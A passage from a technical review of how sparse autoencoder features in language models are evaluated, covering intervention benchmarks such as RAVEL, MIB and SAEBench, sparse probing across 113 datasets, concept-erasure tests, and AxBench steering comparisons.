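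The size of an SAE's error is also a poor predictor of how much of the model's knowledge is lost. On the country prompts at layer 5, the same Apollo SAE had a squared error of 2,383, compared with 937 for the Bloom SAE, but it preserved slightly more of the model's knowledge. Chaudhary and Geiger take this as weak evidence that training an SAE on the model's later computations helps it preserve the information the model uses.

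### Adding the error back

The usual remedy is to add the base input's reconstruction error to the result of the swap. If f contains the base's latent values and f′ the values after the swap, the new activation is

h(new) = Df′ + b + (h − ĥ) = h + D(f′ − f)

The second form follows because ĥ = Df + b. The model receives its own activation plus the change in the selected latents, so if no latent changes, the activation is exactly h. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction when steering a model with single latents. Karvonen and colleagues use it in parts of SAEBench other than RAVEL, to confine the change to the targeted latents.

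The correction prevents damage to the rest of the activation, but it doesn't show whether the error contains the variable. Suppose a model stores a city's continent along one direction, with +1 for Europe and −1 for Asia, and an SAE reproduces 60% of that value. We then swap every latent, using Paris as the base and Osaka as the source.

| What the model receives | Value on the continent direction |
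|---|---|
| The activation for Paris | 1 |
| The reconstruction for Paris | 0.6 |
| All latents from Osaka, no error | −0.6 |
| All latents from Osaka, error from Paris | −0.2 |
| All latents and the error from Osaka | −1 |

Adding the error for Paris back weakens the swap because it restores 0.4 of the old value. This may be why the correction slightly lowered the RAVEL scores in SAEBench. That small drop doesn't rule out reconstruction as a cause of low scores. If part of the variable is in the error, both versions do worse, because the uncorrected one loses that part and the corrected one keeps its old value.

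The correction can also make a bad SAE score well on isolation. If an SAE reconstructed nothing, the whole activation would be in the error, and swapping its latents could not change any of the model's answers.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation can predict a large fraction of SAE error, so the error isn't just random noise. The size of a small SAE's error on a token also predicts the size of a large SAE's error on the same token. An error with this much linear structure could contain variables such as a city's country or the position of an answer, but neither result shows that it does.

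A direct check would be to swap all the latents in two runs, one keeping the base's reconstruction error and one using the source's. If the variable changed only with the source's error, the latents would be missing an essential part of it. This would help explain why Mueller and colleagues found in MIB that SAE latents did worse than the whole-vector swap for the answer position in Gemma-2.

### Choosing by weight, by mask or by effect

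The classifier in the first RAVEL experiment selected latents that predict the attribute, whether or not the model uses them. A learned mask selects latents as a group, based on the effect of swapping them, so it can include latents that work only in combination.

Another approach is to change one latent at a time and measure the effect on the output. Doing this for every latent is slow, so Mueller, Lee and colleagues estimate the effect from a gradient. They train a probe to detect a concept in the model's last layer and calculate, for each latent i,

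attribution(i) = fᵢ × ∂(probe's logit)/∂fᵢ

This approximates how much the logit depends on the latent being active rather than zero. They then steer with the latent that has the highest average attribution.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives a general form of this estimate. If an edit adds Δ(h) to the activation h, and F(h) is the output of interest, the average effect is approximately

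α = average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

The approximation is reliable only for small edits, because the gradient can change as the edit gets larger. In an example from the same paper, a statistical score selects and ranks 39 latents for a task. Removing the first and the 23rd separately shows that a higher score need not mean a larger effect.

Ranking latents individually and taking only the top few can also leave out useful ones when an SAE has split a concept into several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, from tests with several steering methods and tasks, that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions resemble that of a linear probe tended to steer about equally well.

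The RAVEL results do not show whether classifiers or masks select latents better, because SAEBench changed the model and the SAEs' training as well as the selection method. In the more informative indirect object experiments, general-text SAEs needed many changes whether or not the selection took meaning into account, which suggests that the dictionaries limited control on that task more than the selection did.

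### Latents that detect and latents that change the output

Selection matters more in steering, where the experimenter increases a latent's value to make the model write about a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that earlier work often steered with latents that respond to a concept in the input but do little to produce it in the output.

They measure these roles separately. For each latent, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into token scores, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the fraction of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list.

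For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the highest latent activation on the prompt to the latent's value. They then find the token from the list that the model now ranks highest. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

(1 − r/V) × p

For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is close to the token's probability. The test runs the model once per latent and needs no examples of the concept.

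Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 latents in all. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way round. In the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both.

One latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing a text that ended in "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are forms of "hair", and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

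To test whether the output score identifies good latents for steering, Arad and colleagues let the model continue 50 short prompts by up to 20 tokens and counted the tokens from each latent's list. Without a filter, the average was about 0.5–0.6 per text. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1–1.4, while keeping random subsets of the same size did not raise it significantly. The filter also helped among later layers alone, so it does more than pick out late layers.

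This result is partly circular, since the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. A latent that makes one of these tokens very likely after a neutral prompt will probably also do so after other prompts. Their test on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is more independent. It combines ratings for the presence of the concept, the fluency of the text and how well the text follows instructions, on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the results for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B:

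| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (learned low-rank edit of activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned steering direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
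| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over the original AxBench result. But their own run without a filter also scored higher than the original, possibly because they used different instructions or because the language model that rates the texts is inconsistent. Compared with that run, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

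The filter also removes latents from the average without finding replacements, so the SAE's final score covers only concepts whose latent passed, while the other methods' scores cover all concepts. The experiment shows that some latents steer well and that a test that takes little compute can identify them in advance, but not that the dictionary has such a latent for every concept.

The distinction between detecting and acting applies less to the RAVEL and MIB tests that use masks, because training a mask on the results of swaps already favours latents that affect the answer. Selecting latents by output score might even exclude useful ones in these tests. A latent for a city's country may matter only when a later part of the prompt asks for the country, so increasing it after "In my experience," might not make the model name a country. The distinction better explains the low SAE score in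 the first RAVEL experiment, which used a classifier to select latents.

### The same mask with another dictionary

An experimenter can test the dictionary by keeping the mask and changing the set of features it is applied to. Shafran and colleagues got higher scores this way in MIB, which suggests that the mask can isolate a variable when the dictionary represents it in a suitable form, though training on the task's prompts may explain part of the improvement.

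In the RAVEL test by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values scored 0.57–0.62, compared with about 0.72 for normal SAEs. The learned directions therefore seem to help, but a mask can reach a fair part of the normal score without them. Only SAEs with milder restrictions matched the normal ones.

A dictionary of single latents can also be at fault when a variable needs several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single latents with groups that each span a small subspace. In GPT-2, removing the part of the activation in a selected subspace lowered the average probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, and that of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a random subspace left both unchanged. The variable was thus available in a subspace, while a mask over single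 latents might have to select many latents to capture it.

An SAE may also have the right directions but give them unsuitable values. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) separates the effect of the directions from that of the values by keeping the decoder and the selected latents fixed while computing the latents' values in other ways. Larger values make larger edits, so a fair comparison also has to control the strength of the edits.

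### Causal sparse distillation

Two abstracts from the ICML 2026 workshop programme, *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* and *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, describe a more direct test of the dictionary, called causal sparse distillation (CSD). CSD starts from a place where DAS has already found the variable and measures how much of the DAS swap's effect a few SAE latents can reproduce.

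1. Use DAS to find a subspace whose swaps have the required effect. This subspace is the teacher.
2. Take an existing SAE and leave its dictionary unchanged.
3. Choose a small number of latents, K, so that swapping them imitates the teacher's swap as closely as possible.
4. Divide the effect of the sparse swap by that of the DAS swap to get the recovery.
5. Repeat the test with K random latents.

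Suppose the DAS swap succeeds in 90% of cases and the chosen latents succeed in 72%, so the recovery is 80%. If random latents succeed in 20% of cases, the selection has found something specific, but if they succeed in 70%, the same recovery is almost no evidence that it has.

The test was calibrated on an artificial benchmark with 16 settings, which has known right latents and distractors that correlate with them. A version of CSD with a sparsity penalty found the right latents with an F1 score of 1.00, while a binary mask and a method based on differences between averages failed. The masks in RAVEL and MIB could also pick latents that only correlate with the right ones. However, the abstract doesn't show how badly the binary mask failed, and real dictionaries may not have distractors of this kind.

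On language models, the outcomes differ by task:

- In multiple-choice questions, the selected latents beat random ones at some of the places where DAS works. A compact set of latents in an existing SAE can therefore carry much of a variable's effect.
- In RAVEL, recovery can be high, but random latents sometimes do just as well. One possible reason is that information about an entity is spread over many latents, so that almost any group moves the answer about equally.
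- In a model with 27 billion parameters, there are places where DAS works but a small set of latents does not. Here the dictionary seems to be at fault, at least for anyone who wants to describe the variable with a few latents.

In MIB, SAE latents did worse than neurons on the multiple-choice task. CSD's result on this task is compatible with that finding, since CSD compares the chosen latents with random latents and DAS, and the abstracts report no comparison with neurons. The abstracts also don't give K or the recovery in individual cases, so it's unclear how close the best latents come to DAS.

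The strongest evidence that the dictionary matters is that its geometry predicts recovery before anyone runs CSD. The prediction uses the decoder's stable rank, which measures roughly how many independent directions it covers, and how closely its best K directions align with the DAS subspace. Across the Gemma and Qwen cases where DAS works, these two measures predicted recovery with an R² of 0.89 on held-out cases and 0.80 on held-out models. Model size alone had an R² of −2.00, meaning its squared errors were three times those from always guessing the average.

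However, recovery is only as meaningful as the DAS subspace used as the reference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the DAS loss keeps falling as the effect grows, whereas other losses are lowest at a chosen target effect. If DAS has found a subspace with a larger effect than the variable normally has, latents that reproduce the normal effect would still show incomplete recovery, and the dictionary would look worse than it is.

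## Tests that use linear probes as the reference

An interchange intervention requires a task that the model can do and a hypothesis about how it does that task, so the experiments so far cover only a few variables. Because a linear probe requires only labelled texts, researchers have been able to use probes to test SAEs on more than a hundred variables, including whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a headline made the front page. These tests reveal less about each variable, however, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

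### Sparse probing

A sparse probe is a linear classifier whose only inputs are the values of a few latents. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on labelled texts and encode its activations with the SAE.
2. For each latent i, calculate |average of fᵢ over the positive texts − average of fᵢ over the negative texts|.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences.
4. Train a logistic regression, the standard kind of linear probe, on these k values and test it on new texts.

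If k is 1, a high score means that a single latent nearly matches the variable. The natural upper reference is a probe on the whole activation, which shows how well a linear classifier can read the variable at that layer. A probe on k neurons chosen by the same rule shows how well the same method works without an SAE.

The SAE computes its latents from the activation, so it can't add information, and it usually loses some. A sparse probe on the latents could still do better than a probe on the activation when the training data are scarce or unreliable. Because it uses only a few latents that already stand for concepts, it has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the data than a probe on thousands of neurons.

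### The comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Some variables are simple, such as whether a place is in Italy or a text contains the phrase "living room". Others are much harder, such as whether one statement follows from another. The prompts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the probes read only the activation at the last token.

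The main experiments used the public GemmaScope SAEs and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where probes on raw activations did best. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive text higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training texts), XGBoost (a collection of decision trees) and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each. For the SAEs they used only logistic regression, with 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million. In preliminary tests, dictionary size hardly mattered, but SAEs with more active latents gave better probes, so the researchers used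 the least sparse SAE of each size. They based this choice on test scores, which if anything helped the SAEs.

They then compared the methods under five conditions:

| Condition | What varied | SAE probes compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | The best of the five baselines |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | The best of the five baselines |
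| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | The best of the five baselines |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Eight test sets with translated or altered prompts | Logistic regression |

For the first three conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues used a method they call a quiver of arrows, in which each arrow is a probing method available to someone who must pick one. For each dataset, they chose the baseline with the highest AUC on validation data, which are examples held back from training, and recorded its AUC on the test data. They then added the SAE probes to the options and chose again. The change in test AUC measures how much having the SAE probes available helps. This method doesn't work for label noise or covariate shift, where the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so for those conditions they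 compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

Under standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the list slightly lowered the average test AUC. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting. With noisy labels, the SAE probe was no better than logistic regression on average, and under covariate shift it often generalised worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated every test except covariate shift and got the same overall result, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets.

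Under covariate shift, a latent for a concept can fail when the wording changes, although one might expect it to keep working. One latent detected "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French prompts, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Removing latents with irrelevant descriptions raised the AUC on two of three shifted datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, which is small compared with the drop. The descriptions were also sometimes misleading. Of the eight latents for "living room", the one a language model ranked least relevant, described as a latent for laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC on the French prompts.

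### Why single wins do not add up

SAE probes outperform the baselines on some datasets, but a user has to choose a probe before seeing the test results. Suppose the user picks the probe with the highest validation AUC, and the best baseline scores 0.90 on both the validation and test data of two datasets. On the first dataset, an SAE probe scores 0.92 on both, so choosing it gains 0.02. On the second, an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation but 0.87 on the test, so choosing it loses 0.03. Adding SAE probes therefore lowers the average test AUC from 0.90 to 0.895, even though the SAE probe is better on the first dataset.

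Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure puts SAEs at some disadvantage, because each additional SAE probe is another chance for a lucky validation score. But this doesn't explain the negative result, because SAE probes also averaged lower than logistic regression in every condition when they compared the two directly.

A fairer complaint is that the study used one layer for every task. A reader commenting on *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study on the LessWrong forum, pointed out that a concept might take up a few latents at one layer and be spread over many at another. That spread would hurt a probe restricted to k latents more than a probe on the whole activation. Someone replied that using one layer somewhat favours the baselines, but doubted that it made a big difference.

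Another commenter questions whether even an ideal SAE, with one latent for every feature of the model, would pass this test. Few models are likely to have a feature for front-page headlines, and a probe that can combine thousands of numbers is well suited to a label that matches no single feature. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that knowing the model's true features might help a probe only a little.

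Mismatched labels can't fully explain why SAEs fall behind probes, because SAEs also fall behind when the labels are the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so a perfect SAE would detect each feature with one latent. The best SAE design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression probes on the activations.

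### Apparent advantages and simple baselines

Several results in the study first looked like successes for SAEs, including one that came from using all the tokens of a prompt instead of just the last. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes using each latent's highest value over the whole prompt slightly outperformed ordinary probes. The ordinary probes used each neuron's highest value, which is a weak baseline because the maximum of a single neuron means little.

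Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same pooling of latents on a random sample of 60 datasets. Against probes on the last token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baseline a better way to combine tokens, borrowed from attention:

score = w₁(h₁ · v) + w₂(h₂ · v) + … + w_T(h_T · v)

Here h₁ to h_T are the activations at the prompt's T tokens, v is a learned direction used to read the variable, and the weights w are the softmax of the activations' dot products with a second learned direction, q. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the probe can learn which tokens matter. With this baseline included, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. The three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, which suggests that the comparison left out some of the 60 datasets and depends on only a few wins.

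Sparse autoencoders and ordinary logistic regression both exposed labelling errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text also fired on many sentences labelled as grammatical, and most of these were in fact ungrammatical, such as "He will can go". Kantamneni and colleagues found the same kind of mislabelled sentence by looking at cases where logistic regression confidently disagreed with the label, so finding these errors did not require a sparse autoencoder.

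Part of the SAE's advantage on CoLA did remain. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the original labels. On the contradicted sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression. But all three had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the ones whose labels were right. Its advantage seems to come from being less affected by the bad labels, rather than from being better at classifying grammar.

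In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues also found this flaw in the dataset without the SAE, by running the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it responded most strongly to punctuation.

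According to the post, SAEs still made this kind of investigation considerably easier because public tools already list what each latent responds to. The post also predicts that the baseline will miss a flaw that is only the second or third most important cue, since a single probe gives one direction while an SAE gives a list of latents. These are reasonable arguments for using SAEs to find unexpected patterns, but none of the experiments tested them.

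### Single latents in SAEBench

SAEBench includes a narrower form of sparse probing, with k set to 1, 2 or 5. Karvonen and colleagues made 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. They average each latent's activation over all the tokens of a text and report accuracy instead of AUC.

The reference here is a probe on the same number of neurons as latents, rather than a full probe. All the SAEs did significantly better than this baseline, which scored 0.65 with a single neuron at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In the MIB results, by contrast, masked neurons were at least as good as masked latents. The difference in the tests explains much of this contrast. A probe with one input benefits greatly from a unit that matches the variable by itself, whereas a mask can select as many neurons as it needs. Latents can therefore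 be better than neurons for reading a variable from a single unit without being better for changing that variable.

The advantage of latents over neurons also depends partly on the number of candidates, because searching 65,000 latents gives more chances to match a label than searching about 2,000 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs nearly matched normal ones with a single latent, and that the gap was only 3–8% with five.

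Differences between SAE designs were small. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores fell within a narrow range across designs, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight designs on their own datasets and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a new design clearly beat the available baselines on SAEBench's probing tasks but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets. Gains on SAEBench's tasks may therefore not carry over to a wider range of variables.

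### Removing an unwanted attribute

Sparse probing measures only detection. Two other tests in SAEBench change the latents and measure the effect on a probe.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) grew out of SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024 for correcting a biased classifier. A person looks at the latents that most affect the classifier, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this into an automatic test. In one version, the task is to tell professors from nurses in short biographies:

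1. Train a linear classifier on a biased set that contains only male professors and female nurses. The classifier can use gender as a cue as well as profession.
2. Test it on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions, where relying on gender causes mistakes.
3. Train another probe to detect gender and use it to find the latents that carry gender.
4. Set the 20 strongest of these to zero and test the biased classifier again on the balanced set.

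The probe reads the SAE's output directly, so a latent's contribution to it is a simple product. The score for selecting latents is

attribution(i) = (dᵢ · w) × (average of fᵢ on positive texts − average of fᵢ on negative texts)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and w the weights of the gender probe. The second factor rules out latents that are equally active for both genders.

The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

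SCR = (A(after removal) − A(before)) / (A(reference) − A(before))

A is accuracy on the balanced set, and the reference is a probe trained directly on profession. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 65% to 80% and the reference reaches 95%, the score is 0.5. The score can be low either because the latents don't contain all the information about gender or because removing them also removes information about profession.

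SAEBench adds the reconstruction error back in this test, so any gender information in the error remains and lowers the score. Karvonen and colleagues argue that setting latents to zero is a stricter test than steering or RAVEL. A few latents may be enough to push the model towards a new answer, but erasing a variable requires finding all the latents that carry it.

In the 2024 paper, a language model replaced the human in SHIFT and judged which latents were related to gender or profession. Its judgments agreed moderately with labels assigned by hand, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. SCR scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, and SAEBench omits the judge. Omitting it makes the test faster, but the score no longer depends on whether anyone could recognise the latents as being about gender, which was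 the point of SHIFT.

### Damaging one probe and sparing the others

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a dataset with several classes, whereas SCR needs two attributes that can be correlated artificially. The experimenters train one probe per class, use the attribution score to find the latents that contribute most to each probe, and then set the latents for one class at a time to zero. If those latents isolate the class, the probe for that class should become much less accurate and the other probes should hardly change.

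Let A(j) be the normal accuracy of the probe for class j, and A(i, j) its accuracy after the removal of the latents for class i. Then

TPP = average of [A(j) − A(i, j)] where i = j, minus average of [A(j) − A(i, j)] where i ≠ j

Karvonen and colleagues print the subtractions inside the brackets in the opposite order, which would make a good score negative. The version here matches their description of high scores as good.

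Here is an invented example with three professions. The entries are accuracies in percent:

| Latents removed | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 93 | 94 |
| Accountant | 65 | 92 | 89 |
| Architect | 94 | 69 | 93 |
| Attorney | 86 | 92 | 58 |

The probes lose 30, 24 and 36 points when their own latents are missing, an average of 30. The other six losses are 1, 5, 1, 1, 9 and 1 points, an average of 3. The TPP score is therefore 27 points, or 0.27. The losses of 5 and 9 points between accountants and attorneys suggest that these two professions share some latents, perhaps for office work.

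Removing no features gives a score of 0, and so does removing all of them if every probe's accuracy then falls by the same amount. TPP avoids a problem with the RAVEL score, on which an intervention that does not separate the variables at all can get about half the maximum score. The highest possible TPP score depends on how far probe accuracy can fall. If half of the texts belong to the class, a probe with no information left is right 50% of the time, so the maximum in this example would be 44 points.

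### How SAE designs rank

SAEBench compares these scores with loss recovered, the usual measure of reconstruction:

loss recovered = (H(reconstruction) − H(zero)) / (H(normal) − H(zero))

H is the model's cross-entropy loss in predicting the next token, with the activation replaced by its reconstruction, replaced by zeros, or left as it is. The seven designs differ mainly in how they keep latents inactive. For example, a batch top-k SAE fixes the number of active latents on average over many tokens rather than for each token. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B; the entry for TPP and dictionary size comes from the GemmaScope SAEs:

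| Score | Best design at usual sparsity | Effect of a larger dictionary | Best number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Batch top-k, if under 100 are active | Better | As many as possible |
| Single-latent probing | Matryoshka, by a small margin | Little difference | Moderate |
| SCR | Matryoshka | Worse for most designs | Moderate |
| TPP | Matryoshka | Worse | Over 400 |

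Reconstruction does not predict the ranking on the other tests. With fewer than 100 active latents, the ranking on loss recovered, from best to worst, was batch top-k, top-k, JumpReLU (which zeroes latents below a learned threshold), gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and the original design. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven but had the best SCR and TPP scores. The original design was last on loss recovered, SCR and TPP, so very poor reconstruction may still be a warning sign. But when it had 65,000 latents, with more than 200 active, it had the highest single-latent probing score of all.

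The best sparsity level depends on the test. SAEs with fewer active latents are often easier to interpret, but those with many more do better on TPP and RAVEL. An SAE tuned for one of these tests may therefore do badly on another. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50–150 active latents as a compromise.

Feature splitting may explain the effect of dictionary size, because removing 20 latents erases less of a concept when each latent is narrower. Matryoshka SAEs, which limit splitting, generally improved on SCR with size. Karvonen and colleagues call Matryoshka the only design that gets better at separating concepts as it grows, but their more detailed analysis reports that SCR also improved for the original SAE design. All the dictionaries were trained on the same amount of data, so the larger ones may also have been less fully trained.

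These rankings are not very stable. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared in the smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because that model represents professions and demographics less well. Karvonen and colleagues updated the suite in March 2025 and changed how they trained the original design, which moved it from among the best on feature absorption to the worst. They suspect the older SAEs had scored well because many of their latents never fired.

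The suite also tests unlearning, in which the experimenter sets latents for dangerous biology to negative values and checks whether the model can no longer answer questions on that subject but can still answer others. Gemma-2-2B did well enough before the intervention on only one of the available test sets, so this score is less informative.

### Random models and the limits of probes

As a check, Karvonen and colleagues trained two sets of top-k SAEs, one on the finished Pythia-1B and one on the same model with its random starting weights. The SAEs for the finished model scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR, but lower on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing TPP scores between models, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy.

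The warning is sensible, but a probe that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose, which should lower the score. A more likely reason for the high score is that a random model's activations still reflect which words are in the text. A few latents for words like "court" and "client" could then carry most of the information the attorney probe uses, and removing them would lower only that probe's accuracy. If so, an SAE can get a high TPP score without latents for anything the model has learned.

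The same experiment shows most clearly that a successful probe establishes only that information is present in a form the classifier can read. Probes on the full activations reached an average accuracy of 94% in the finished model and 84% in the random one. The random model's activations evidently contain information about a text's topic or language, but the model cannot be using it for any learned task.

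A successful probe does not imply that any single latent carries the variable. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the model's angle estimates with an AUC of 0.925, but no individual latent passed the tests for this variable.

SCR and TPP are causal tests, but they measure the effect on a probe. The experimenter changes the latents and passes the resulting activation straight to a classifier. These tests take only minutes because they don't run the language model's later layers. They can show that one group of latents contains what a probe uses to recognise attorneys and another contains what it uses to recognise architects. To find out whether the language model uses either group, the experimenter has to put the changed activation back into the model and examine its output.

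## Steering one concept when several are present

In steering, the experimenter puts a changed activation back into the model, usually to make it write about a concept such as baseball. Unlike an interchange intervention, steering has no source input and no predicted answer, so a person, another language model or a probe has to judge the result. But experimenters can test hundreds of concepts without writing a causal model for each.

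### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of learned direction on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers in each model, they sampled 500 concepts from the automatically written descriptions of GemmaScope latents in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue.

For each description, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contain the concept, and 72 examples without it came from Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions. These texts were the training data for the supervised methods. The test set for detection also has hard cases, in which a related word appears with a different meaning.

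Every concept therefore has a latent that is supposed to match it, which favours the SAE. But if a description is wrong, the SAE's latent represents something else, while the supervised methods still learn the described concept from the new texts.

Detection is scored by AUC. For steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the experimenters add a multiple of the method's direction to its activations. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean:

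score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and reported the score on five others. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) | Wins against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
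| LoReFT | Not tested | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE, latent with the description | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested | – |

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer a concept at the same time. In their text, they report win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference of means, but the text does not match their table.

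The smallest score above zero is 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least five in six of its answers got a zero on one of the ratings. Most steering methods that use a single direction did badly. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE. One likely reason is that a probe's weights only have to separate the two sets of texts, so they can include directions that cancel irrelevant variation. Adding those directions to an activation changes more than the concept. The difference of means follows the average shift in activations between the two sets, and it steered more than twice as well as the probe.

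Choosing the latent with the highest AUC on the training texts closed about nine tenths of the detection gap between the SAE and the probe. Bad descriptions, or latents that match them poorly, therefore explain most of that gap. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering at all. The detection scores deserve some caution, because counting words alone reached 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote most of the negative ones, so differences in style may have helped every method that trained on them.

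### Replies about the choice of latents

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's poor performance to the descriptions, which tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Arad and colleagues kept the descriptions but filtered out latents that had little effect on the output. After this change, the SAE outperformed ReFT-r1 at one of the two layers they tested.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the descriptions. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. A latent counts as detecting a topic if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They matched latents to tags with a modified F1 score:

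F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN), where c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10, so a false positive counts ten times as much as in the ordinary F1 score. They wanted this heavier penalty because users often leave out minor topics, so a good latent will have many apparent false positives. The penalty favours latents and thresholds that pick out only posts where the topic is prominent.

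They then dropped rare tags, as well as latents with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. With a separate strength for each pair, steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but stayed below prompting.

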